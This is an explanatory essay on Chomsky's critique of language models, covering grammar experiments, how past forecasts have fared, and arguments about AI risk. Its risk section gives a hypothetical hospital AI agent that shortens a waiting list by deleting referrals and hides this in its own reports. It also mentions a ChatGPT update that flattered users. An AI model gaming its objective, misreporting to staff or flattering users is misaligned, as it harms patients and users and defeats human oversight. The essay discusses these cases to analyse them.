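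However, "better than guessing" covers some very small effects. Suppose that a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2a - 1$$

By this measure, the model trained on 10 million words scored 36% on the island pairs, 11% on the questions and 6% on the binding pairs. With thousands of test sentences, even 6% is statistically significant, but few people would say that a child with that score had learned the rule.

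The researchers also tested a Markov model that uses only the previous four words, and its scores weaken the case further. After 10 million words it averaged 60.4%, about three points behind the transformer. It nearly matched the transformer on *wanna*, with 77.4%, and beat it on question formation, with 60.7%. No one thinks that a window of four words can capture the structural rule for questions, so a score of 55% or 60% on the question pairs is not evidence that a model has learned that rule. A good score on *wanna* may likewise come from familiar word sequences. The results on islands and binding are more convincing, because at 100 million words the transformer beat the Markov model by 18 points on islands and by 30 on binding.

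Linguists have argued most about question formation, and on it the transformers' accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.9% as the training set grew tenfold. Yang and colleagues write that models trained on the child-like text consistently did better on question formation than models trained on Wikipedia, but in their table the Wikipedia models score higher at every size. Bazin and colleagues, who survey this experiment alongside the BabyLM results, conclude that the refutation of Chomsky's argument "does not follow" from them. They add that the results don't prove the need for universal grammar either.

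### How children compare

Children do not know these rules from the start. Yang and colleagues collected the following figures from older experiments, in which children acted out sentences or produced their own:

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands like *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands formed by relative clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |
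| Question formation | 38% (3;2 to 4;7) | 80% (4;7 to 5;11) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4;6) | 89.4% (6 to 6;6) |

(Ages such as 4;7 mean four years and seven months.)

These percentages can't be compared directly with the models' scores. A child who has to produce a question can make many different errors, so 38% is not worse than guessing. The rates of improvement are more informative. Children go from 57.5% to almost 90% on binding in about two years, while the transformers were still at 73% after 100 million words, more than a six-year-old is likely to have heard. The children also improved greatly on question formation, where the models did not improve at all.

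So the children must have had something the models lacked. Chomsky would say it was inborn grammar. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases to a small transformer trained on 10 million words. The first was practice on nested brackets before training on English. The second guided the model's attention along the tree structure of each sentence. The third imitated a young child's short memory by making the model favour recent words, a preference that weakened over time.

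The tree-guided model did best on general tests of grammar, but on PoSH-Bench the differences were small and inconsistent. Tree guidance helped with questions and binding, while combining brackets with short memory helped with islands. The improvement on questions somewhat supports the idea that learners need a preference for structure. However, no bias closed the gap, and the researchers tried only one version of each.

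Bazin and colleagues see another difference between children and models. Speech is the only language infants get, yet in one study a GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on as much text from Wikipedia. They infer that children either have different biases from models or respond to something in speech that models can't detect, such as who is talking. Results on PoSH-Bench were less uniform, because the type of text made a large difference for *wanna*, which rarely occurs on Wikipedia.

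### Does slow learning mean a low ceiling?

Children learn more per word than models do, but this gap would limit what a model could eventually do only if the text ran out first. Suppose a child masters a rule after 50 million words and a model needs 1,000 times as many. The model would need 50 billion words, so a developer with trillions would have more than enough.

For English grammar, the gap does close. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine constructions in PoSH-Bench, including the questions on which the small models had made no progress. These scores show that a model family can learn much less efficiently than children from as much language as a child hears and still produce systems that handle the same sentences well. They do not show that more text alone made the difference, because GPT-5.4 is also larger than GPT-2 and OpenAI trained it differently.

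Inefficient learning matters more when there is little text to learn from, as with a language that few people write or a subject that nobody has written about. GPT-2's score on *wanna* is a small example. The model had trained on far more text than any child hears, but most of that text was too formal to include the word, and the model scored below chance.

Although a large language model needs a vast amount of training, it can often pick up a new task afterwards from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test the BabyLM entries this way, but found that models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. They cite a 2022 estimate that the internal mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The BabyLM entries also scored close to chance on a test of everyday knowledge about the world,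 even when they did well on grammar. A model can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as much language as a child hears, but it seems to need much more text to acquire other abilities that make chatbots useful.

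## What did the linguistic critique predict about machine capability, and what happened?

Developers trained models on far more words than any child hears, and the models learned to translate, write programs and pass exams. These results refute Chomsky, as people often say they do, only if he said they would not happen. He made few statements about the future of machines, and some are compatible with almost any outcome, so it helps to ask what result would have shown each one false.

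### "Eons away"

*Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), a podcast interview, carried the headline "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" The *singularity* is a hypothetical time when machines outgrow human intelligence and improve themselves faster than people can follow. Chomsky's reasons were less sweeping than the headline. He said that a program is a theory written in a notation a machine can execute, so we should ask whether it gives any insight, and that existing programs gave none. He concluded that the task was to design "a theory of being smart", and said, "We're eons away from doing that."

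Read as a forecast, this claims that we are nowhere near a theory of intelligence and that nobody can build an intelligent machine without one. The first claim was plausible in 2013 and still is. The second is about engineering, and engineers have often built things that worked before there was a theory to explain them. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. Chomsky may have meant the second claim as a definition, so that a machine we learned nothing from could not count as intelligent, however well it performed. In that case no machine could have proved him wrong, but he also made no prediction about performance.

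*Fair play for machines* (2013), a critical blog post from that December, summarises what seems to be the same interview. By its account, Chomsky said that forty years of AI had given almost no insight into thought, and that IBM's chess program Deep Blue had advanced only computer engineering. The blogger replied that everyone judges Ken Jennings intelligent because he wins at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so IBM's Watson, which beat him, should be judged intelligent too. They disagreed about what to call intelligent but largely agreed about the future, since the blogger also thought the singularity was science fiction.

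Chomsky's second reason was the record of people who predicted otherwise. "I've been listening to this for 60 years," he says in Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)*, probably from 2016. By his account, the promised machines were always six months away. He had a point, since the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, and it took forty for one to beat the champion. But a run of bad forecasts is only evidence that the forecasters misjudged the timing, and it doesn't show what machines are unable to do.

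In the same report, Chomsky said that grandmasters had spent years working out the possible situations for chess programs, which then did better than a player with half an hour to think. He also said that nobody had any grasp of how to get a machine to do anything like the creative activities of "every four-year-old child". His account of chess programs became out of date in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, and beat one of the strongest programs that human experts had helped to tune. His remark about children is harder to judge because it depends on what "creative" means. Chatbots are creative in text if the word means saying new things that suit the situation, but if it means choosing freely, no behaviour could show whether a machine does so.

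Translation shows most clearly what Chomsky got right and wrong. MIT hired him in 1955 to work on a translation project whose members believed that if they understood enough about what a translator does, they could program it. He told AlterNet in 2016 that he had thought this "pie-in-the-sky" and that time had proved him right. He said Google's translator was useful for getting "the rough idea" but gave no insight into translation. Three months later, Google began moving the service to a neural network trained on pairs of translated sentences. Google's own researchers reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors than in the old system. Chomsky was right that the project's approach would fail, but engineers found another that worked without a better understanding of what translators do.

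Chomsky never denied that this could happen. In an interview published by Talks at Google (2018), he called Google Translate a "brute force engineering achievement" and compared it to a bulldozer, saying that using one is much easier than digging with a shovel but teaches us nothing about the world. He also thought someone could conceivably program a radiologist's skill at reading x-rays. These examples suggest that he didn't expect machines to stay weak.

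### Four weeks before ChatGPT

In early November 2022, Chomsky appeared by video at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, alongside Gary Marcus. Kahn (2022), who interviewed both men at the event, reported on it in *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI*. AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, has several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

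In *‘Playing with fancy toys’*, Taylor reports that Chomsky called current systems "good engineering" but "not good science". He valued live transcription, because he is hard of hearing, but saw no point in GPT "beyond helping some student fake an exam". The remark about science is a judgement, not a forecast. The remark about GPT held up poorly, and by the following May Chomsky himself expected more useful applications of AI engineering, including some in the sciences.

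Marcus made a riskier prediction, that 2023 would bring the first death by suicide attributable to one of these systems. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the program. Nobody can be certain that the chatbot caused his death, but people did attribute it to the chatbot in the year Marcus named.

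Marcus also said that within a couple of years cheap machine-made misinformation would be "devastating to the democratic process". In December 2024 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of the cases, and thought that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. This is evidence against Marcus's prediction, although he had not said how much damage would be devastating.

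Marcus's best-known statement on capability is the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. As a general forecast of stagnation it failed within a year, but his main complaint was that neural networks are unreliable and need help from programs that follow explicit rules. A few months later he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not reach general intelligence by 2029. He proposed five tests, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Musk would have won if a machine passed at least three, but he did not take the bet. This forecast is much better than "hitting a wall" because other people can check it, but it isn't due yet.

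### The essay and the interview

People usually cite the 2023 essay for the view that language models' capabilities are tightly limited. In it, Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the differences between such programs and people "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". They said ChatGPT's programmers would continue to struggle to make it both original and inoffensive. They expected the programs to be useful in "some narrow domains", such as helping with computer programming or suggesting rhymes for light verse. Yet they did not rule out machines that surpass people in every respect, writing that "That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking".

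Eight weeks later, Polychroniou asked Chomsky whether machines were likely to become smarter than humans. If the question was about human performance, he replied, "the answer is: definitely yes". This was a modest claim, because his evidence was that such programs already existed, like the calculator in a laptop. He also thought it "quite possible" that future engineering projects would match and even surpass human performance. He said that only human linguistic competence was out of reach, and that no future innovation "in this kind of AI" could change that. He had explained the same distinction between competence and performance to Katz in 2012, with the example that the rules of arithmetic you know cover any two numbers, though in practice you soon run out of time and memory.

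The essay and the interview conflict on what chatbots will get wrong but agree that linguists can learn little from them. According to the essay, a chatbot might well misread a simple sentence, and its predictions will always be dubious. Those are failures of performance, which more data should make rarer by Chomsky's account in the May interview. The conflict therefore remains even if the essay's "limitations" are read as limits on competence alone. Since Chomsky says that Watumull wrote the essay, the interview is the better guide to what Chomsky himself expected.

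Chomsky's argument about competence also has a gap, because it holds chatbots to a standard meant for theories. He told Polychroniou that chatbots cannot match human competence because their design keeps them from meeting "the minimal condition of adequacy for a theory of human language", which is to separate possible languages from impossible ones. But an Italian child has full command of Italian without being a theory of Italian, let alone of all human languages. Chomsky's argument makes sense only if every program is a theory, as he had told Danaylov, and then it concerns what the program explains, not what it can do.

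*Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (2023), which Chomsky co-wrote, describes neural networks as "intentionally dependent on actual language behaviors". This is a criticism of them as models of competence, but it is also a reason to expect them to become good at those behaviours.

Chomsky allows that a creature very unlike us can have greater competence than we do. He told Polychroniou that the desert ants in his backyard have minuscule brains but exceed human navigational capacities "in principle, not just performance". So his view permits a machine that works in a completely inhuman way and is still better than people at many things.

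### From explanation to capability

People who cite Chomsky as a reason to expect weak machines need an argument like this:

1. Language models do not explain human language.
2. So they do not produce language in the way people do.
3. Competence across many fields requires a human-like grammar, or human-like explanation.
4. So language models will not become competent across many fields.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Your neighbour's brain presumably produces language much as yours does, but it explains nothing until someone finds out how it works. Step 2 may well be true for other reasons, though, such as the amount of text models need.

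The third step needs an independent defence, and nothing in linguistics supplies one. Chomsky's arguments concern what grammars can describe and how children acquire them, not what it takes to prove a theorem or repair a program.

Calculators and chess programs show that a machine can master a single task without working as people do. A defender of step 3 can reply that mastering many tasks is different. When people meet an unfamiliar problem, they look for an explanation, and this ability carries over from one field to another. A machine that relies on shortcuts would need a new one for each field. This is a respectable hypothesis, and it fitted the record well in 2013. Deep Blue, for example, could not even play draughts. The hypothesis also predicts that a system that doesn't look for explanations as people do should do well where its training data are dense and fail when the problems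 are new.

If a language model nevertheless solves new problems in many fields, then either wide competence does not require human-like explanation, or the model has acquired something that serves the same purpose. The first possibility contradicts step 3, and the second contradicts the essay's claim that these programs lack what explanation requires. Whichever is true, the conclusion fails and the forecast was wrong.

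### How the statements have fared

| Who and when | Statement | What would show it false | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky to Danaylov, 2013 | A theory of being smart is "eons away" | A theory that explains intelligence | No such theory, but capable systems arrived without one |
| Chomsky to Mirfakhraie, April 2023 | Language models cannot shed light on how people acquire language | A confirmed finding about human learning that researchers reached through a model | Linguists have proposed experiments, but the question is open |
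| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023 | Machine learning predictions will "always" be dubious | Reliable answers to demanding new problems | False where answers can be checked, and errors persist elsewhere |
| The same | The programs cannot explain the rules of syntax | Correct analyses of new sentences | False of some later models |
| The same | Programmers will keep struggling to balance novelty with acceptable content | A chatbot that reliably does both | True so far |
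| Chomsky to Polychroniou, May 2023 | More data will improve the simulation | Larger models that perform no better | True |
| The same | Programs can surpass human performance | Nothing, since calculators already had | True, but too easily |

The essay deserves credit for its statement about balance. An OpenAI update meant to make ChatGPT more agreeable went too far, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad decisions. The company withdrew the update in April 2025, more than two years after the essay.

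The word "always" made the claim especially easy to refute, because one good counterexample is enough. Mathematics provides one, since experts can check a proof whatever produced it. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year for the world's best school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model that worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. The official graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but it had chosen the graders, who were three former medallists. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

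The problems were new, so the models could not have stored the answers, though they had certainly trained on thousands of older competition problems. A sceptic can say that olympiad mathematics is a narrow genre with familiar tricks. But "The False Promise of ChatGPT" predicted trouble with more basic things, such as gravity, and most people who understand gravity could not solve one of these problems.

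Programming has a similar history. The benchmark SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of them. By late 2025 several developers reported more than 70% on a vetted subset. Those are the companies' own figures, and some models may have seen the fixes in training, since they are public. The tasks at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, were new, so models could not have trained on them. Google reported that its system solved 10 of the 12, and OpenAI reported all 12, one more than the best human team.

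"The False Promise of ChatGPT" granted that chatbots could help with programming, but counted it as a narrow domain, along with suggesting rhymes. But a program can control a laboratory instrument, analyse a set of medical records or train another model, so a system that writes good programs can be useful in many other fields.

For research, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a useful case because anyone can verify its result. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers ordinarily takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7² = 49 for 4 × 4 tables. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, which DeepMind described as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The method was not in the training text. But it is a small advance on a question people had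 already posed, and finding it took no new theory of the kind the essay praises in Einstein.

Their forecast should have been most reliable on language itself. They called the programs linguistically incompetent, but GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the grammatical version of the difficult questions in PoSH-Bench.

### What a defender can still say

One reply is that these are no longer the systems Chomsky and his co-authors criticised. Developers still start by training a model to predict the next word, but they now add a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a model attempts a mathematical problem 100 times and reaches the right answer in five, training adjusts the parameters to make the steps in those five attempts more probable. Over many problems, this rewards reasoning that works, whether or not people often write that way. Developers also connect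 models to search engines, calculators and programs that run code. AlphaEvolve depends on a separate evaluator to score the changes its language model proposes to a program, and the best versions go into the next round.

This reply has some merit, because it suggests that imitating text was not enough on its own. Marcus counts the added tools as support for his long-held view that neural networks need help from symbolic programs. But the reply is a weaker defense of the essay. ChatGPT had already gone through reinforcement learning by March 2023, so a reading that exempts every system with such training also exempts ChatGPT, the essay's own target. The essay's claims also covered "machine learning systems" in general, and reinforcement learning is machine learning. Above all, nobody improved these systems by giving them universal grammar or a linguist's theory of explanation.

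A stronger reply is that the systems remain unreliable. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The olympiad results were also uneven. MathArena, which grades models on new competitions, tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems, but these did not yet include the gold-medal systems. The best scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

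Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result, the probability of finishing *n* steps correctly is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To succeed nine times out of ten, the model could make only about one error in 950 steps. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so it underestimates the success rate of a model that can run its code and detect failures. It is about right for mistakes that cause no visible failure, such as a plausible false statement in the middle of a report.

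So "dubious" still fairly describes much of what chatbots write. But "The False Promise of ChatGPT" called the defects ineradicable, and better training has kept lowering error rates on any given kind of task. A follower of Chomsky who wants to defend a permanent limit should name a task that no such system will ever do well. The essay's own examples have not proved to be such tasks.

### Norvig's forecasts

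Norvig's earlier advice to researchers implied a prediction about general capability, though he made none in his reply to Chomsky. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), he, Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira advised researchers to learn from the vast supply of unlabelled text, and wrote that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They also recommended *nonparametric* models, which keep the details of the data (as a table of word sequences does) rather than compressing them into a fixed set of parameters.

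The advice about unlabelled text was good, since language models train on it. The advice about the type of model was wrong, because transformers, which are elaborate parametric models, replaced the large tables Google was using in 2009. Norvig's side therefore predicted the importance of data better than the kind of model that would use it.

Norvig went much further in October 2023, when he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that the leading models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages and follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on. The models had serious flaws, they wrote, but so did ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

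This claim has the same weakness as Chomsky's about intelligence, because it depends on a definition. Two people could agree on everything GPT-4 could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI. If "general" means broad, the models of 2023 qualified, and hardly any later discovery could have shown otherwise. If it means what OpenAI's charter says, the claim was plainly false, since the best model could fix only about one software fault in fifty in the month the article appeared. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" (2023) set a still higher standard, requiring machines to surpass people in insight, artistic creativity and every other distinctively human faculty.

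The comparison with ENIAC implies that people decades from now will say that general intelligence began with these models. It is too early to judge that forecast. The comparison also implies that later systems would improve on the same basic design. So far, that has held up better than the expectation that the field would have to start again.

### What researchers expected

Chomsky and Norvig were not typical of the people who build language technology. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in that field, natural language processing (NLP), for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Their results cover 327 people who had published regularly in the field's main venues.

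Survey respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could. Only 17% thought that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field this century. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would say so, so the view was much less common than they believed. About half thought that some important applications would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, which is close to the missing premise about grammar.

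Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About half as many believed that scaling up existing methods would solve every problem in their field, so some researchers must have thought a catastrophe plausible without expecting scale to be enough.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey a year before. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

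Doubts about scale lasted longer. In a survey of 475 people for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most AI researchers can therefore agree with Chomsky that language models lack something without sharing his view of what it is, and many expect someone to find it within a few decades.

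## Does the case for AI risk depend on machines understanding language?

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous doesn't specify which design will succeed, or whether a capable machine would understand anything. It rests on three premises:

1. People will build AI systems that can pursue aims effectively across many fields.
2. Some of these systems may have aims that differ from what people want.
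3. People may fail to notice this in time, or may be unable to change or stop the system when they do.

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent control of its booking system and tells it to shorten the waiting list. The agent can do this by finding unused operating time or by deleting referrals. If its training rewarded only shorter lists, it may well delete referrals. Staff who notice can restore the records and change the instruction, but the deletions are much harder to notice if the agent also writes the reports staff rely on. All of this can happen without the agent understanding what a patient is. The same kind of failure could be catastrophic with more powerful systems in charge of more important things.

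Chomsky's claim that language models do not explain human language has no bearing on whether this could happen. The claim that they do not understand language matters only if a lack of understanding limits what they can do, and even then it can affect only the first premise. Chomsky conceded in 2023 that machines might surpass human performance.

The second premise of the risk case requires a system to have aims only in the thin sense that a chess program has them. The program reliably works towards checkmate and changes its moves when the opponent blocks it. Someone might use Chomsky's critique to argue that a system without understanding has no aims at all, but that would not make the chess program any easier to beat.

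### Intelligence as success

Writers on AI risk usually define intelligence in a way that avoids the question of understanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every field of interest, which leaves open how the machine works and whether it has conscious experience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Both definitions concern what Chomsky calls performance.

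*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) objects to a similar definition of intelligence, as achieving complex goals in complex environments. It argues that this definition would make the roundworm *C. elegans* intelligent, because the worm manages to reproduce in a compost heap. That may be a good reason to reserve the word "intelligence" for something else, but it doesn't affect the case for AI risk, which is about systems that succeed at many different goals, whatever we call them.

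Language matters to the risk case in practice because it is a route to capability. In 2019 Russell listed language and common sense among the breakthroughs that researchers still needed, because a machine that could really read could learn much of what people have written down. If language models had never progressed beyond fluent nonsense, the first premise would now have less support. But researchers can test whether a machine can use what it reads, which is what matters here, without first agreeing on what understanding is.

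### Chomsky and Norvig on danger

Chomsky never claimed that AI was safe. Besides warning about automated missile defence, he told Polychroniou that machines caring for patients would make errors that human judgement would have caught. On missile defence, he referred to a "shocking historical record" without naming an incident. In one well-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

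These dangers differ from the one in the case for AI risk, which is a machine that is good at achieving its aims. Chomsky was worried about a machine that makes mistakes after people have given it too much authority, and such a machine needn't be very capable. If anything, his low opinion of chatbots strengthens this worry, since a system without judgement is a poor choice to guard missiles. But that low opinion doesn't rule out the danger in the case for AI risk.

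Chomsky sympathised with attempts at regulation but doubted they would work. He suspected that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that malicious people or institutions would find ways round any safeguards, though he thought this was no reason not to try. In the interview with Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, he called the threats "real enough" and said the most effective response he could think of was education in critical thinking. That response makes sense for disinformation, which he also mentioned to Polychroniou, but it would not have helped in 1983 if the Soviet system had been able to launch missiles by itself.

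Norvig's textbook had used the missile example years before. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Russell, asks in its third edition (2010) whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. Their general worry was that "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". The book describes three ways for a system to go wrong. First, it could misjudge the situation, as when a missile-defence system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates, though the book notes that a human could make the same mistake. Second, its designers could give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might conclude that the surest method is to have no humans. Third, a system that learns may develop behaviour its designers never intended.

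The fourth edition (2020) went further. It dropped the earlier editions' assumption that designers would supply a machine with a fixed objective, because people cannot be relied on to state their objectives correctly. This is Russell's own theme, and a jointly written book doesn't show how much of it came from Norvig. But Norvig also put his name to the second premise of the risk case in 2015, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, which said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

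Some coverage of the 2023 essay was more reassuring than Chomsky's own remarks. Fortune (2023) reported on the day the essay appeared that if AI could never weigh moral arguments, it "may remain a toy and occasional tool", though the same article warned that chatbots could spread conspiracy theories and push users into dangerous decisions. The conclusion that AI may remain a toy doesn't follow, because a machine can be powerful without being able to reason about right and wrong, and the case for AI risk is about such machines. Chomsky and colleagues had opened their essay with the fear that machine learning would degrade science and debase ethics by building a false idea of language and knowledge into technology.

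### An argument from language to safety

Sustained arguments that machines are safe because they cannot master language come from outside Chomsky's school. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, made one in a 2019 paper. They argue that no mathematical model can capture the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue. Since computer programs can only implement mathematical models, no program can reproduce that behaviour. Reproducing it is necessary for general intelligence, so they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

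Landgrebe and Smith begin by arguing that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no collection of examples could be large enough to train a machine. They also argue that much of what speakers mean is implicit, and that both parties keep revising their intentions as they talk. Chomsky could accept all of this, but it has little to do with syntax, the subject of his own arguments.

The paper also describes success as a machine being able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the human having to make any special effort to accommodate it. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that nobody had come close, citing Siri and Alexa. Chatbots now fit much of that description in ordinary written conversations, although they still lose track of things and invent facts.

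Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, turned the paper into a book with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. It places less weight on dialogue alone and more on the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its argument in eight steps, which come to this:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
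2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
4. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict them.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with intelligence equal to or greater than a human's.
6. So the singularity is impossible, and machines will never rule the world.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* defines a *complex system* as one that is open to its surroundings, is driven by energy from outside, and can change its own parts and rules. The weather and the stock market are examples. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against strong AI.

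### Averages that mislead

The most technical part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain what happens without it by means of a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

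$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05$$

so the gamble seems to pay 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then into $90. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with

$$100 \times (1.5 \times 0.6)^{50} \approx 0.52$$

or 52 cents, while the average over all possible players is 100 × 1.05^100, about $13,150. A few enormously lucky players account for nearly all of that average.

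Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much more severe way, and that this undermines machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on a set of examples. That average is a good estimate of the model's error on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. If people and their surroundings keep changing, future cases come from a different distribution, and even excellent training results don't guarantee that the model will do well on them.

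The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on those systems being too open and changeable to model. Even then, "no guarantee" is a weaker claim than "impossible", since people often manage in new situations without a guarantee.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But they are strict materialists, who hold that the brain is a physical system. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. They therefore need some reason other than the lack of such a model to conclude that a trained machine could not do the same.

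### What the critics found

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects that the book shows at most that current mathematics is inadequate. It says that complex systems fit no *known* type of model, but an impossibility proof would have to rule out unknown types as well. He also rejects the third step, because people who build AI are trying to get the same kinds of results as a mind, and they don't have to copy a brain to do that. Human abilities vary, so a machine would only have to reach somewhere within the human range. Similarly, the book says self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof, and he replies that human drivers don't have that either.

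This matters for Landgrebe and Smith's reply to the argument from physics that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. They don't deny that someone who knew the equations and the starting state could run the simulation, but they say nobody will ever obtain these for roughly 10^26 interacting particles. That seems right, but a machine may not need to simulate a brain to do what a brain does, just as a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without simulating one.

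In a review of the book that ends with the words "I am still afraid", the philosopher Simon (2023) asks what it means for people to "cope" with complex systems. We cope with hurricanes mostly by using computer models, which are approximate and often wrong. If that counts as coping, a machine could also cope by using imperfect models. Otherwise, people can't cope with hurricanes, and there is no reason to demand it of a machine. He adds that modelling one particular hurricane precisely is much harder than generating a realistic one. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy a specific person's mind but still possible to build a new system with human-level intelligence.

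Developments since 2022 have challenged the thesis, but Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument in their second edition (2025). In their 2026 essay, they grant that language models get syntax mostly right, but argue that the *benchmarks*, or standard tests, used to support claims of general ability are unreliable. One example is the vetted subset of SWE-bench, a software repair test on which developers had reported scores above 70%. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the published solutions.

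These two defects skew scores in opposite directions, since a model gains from remembering a solution but loses when a flawed test rejects a correct one, as some did. Leading models scored only about 23% on a newer test with private code when it came out, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also longer and harder. They concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models still make progress, if more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

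Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot handle sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because most sentences in a long conversation with a chatbot are new. If they mean new problems, the gold-medal results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad count against the prediction. They could reply that olympiad problems come from a stable genre, unlike the problems of daily life. That would save the thesis, but the thesis would then allow machines to do a great deal.

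### Would their conclusion make us safe?

The University at Buffalo's press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), reports the book's argument that AI will never become uncontrollable. The argument is that there will be no general intelligence, and that there can be no "machine will" because every AI application rests on human intentions. The release also reports the claim that no engineer could build a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

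But a machine that is worse than a crow at finding food in a strange wood could be better than any human at breaking into computers. The case for AI risk requires a system with enough skills to do great harm and avoid correction, which may be far fewer skills than a person has. The point about human intentions doesn't weaken the case either. The hospital's agent acts on its managers' intention to shorten the list, and the trouble arises because what they asked for differs from what they wanted.

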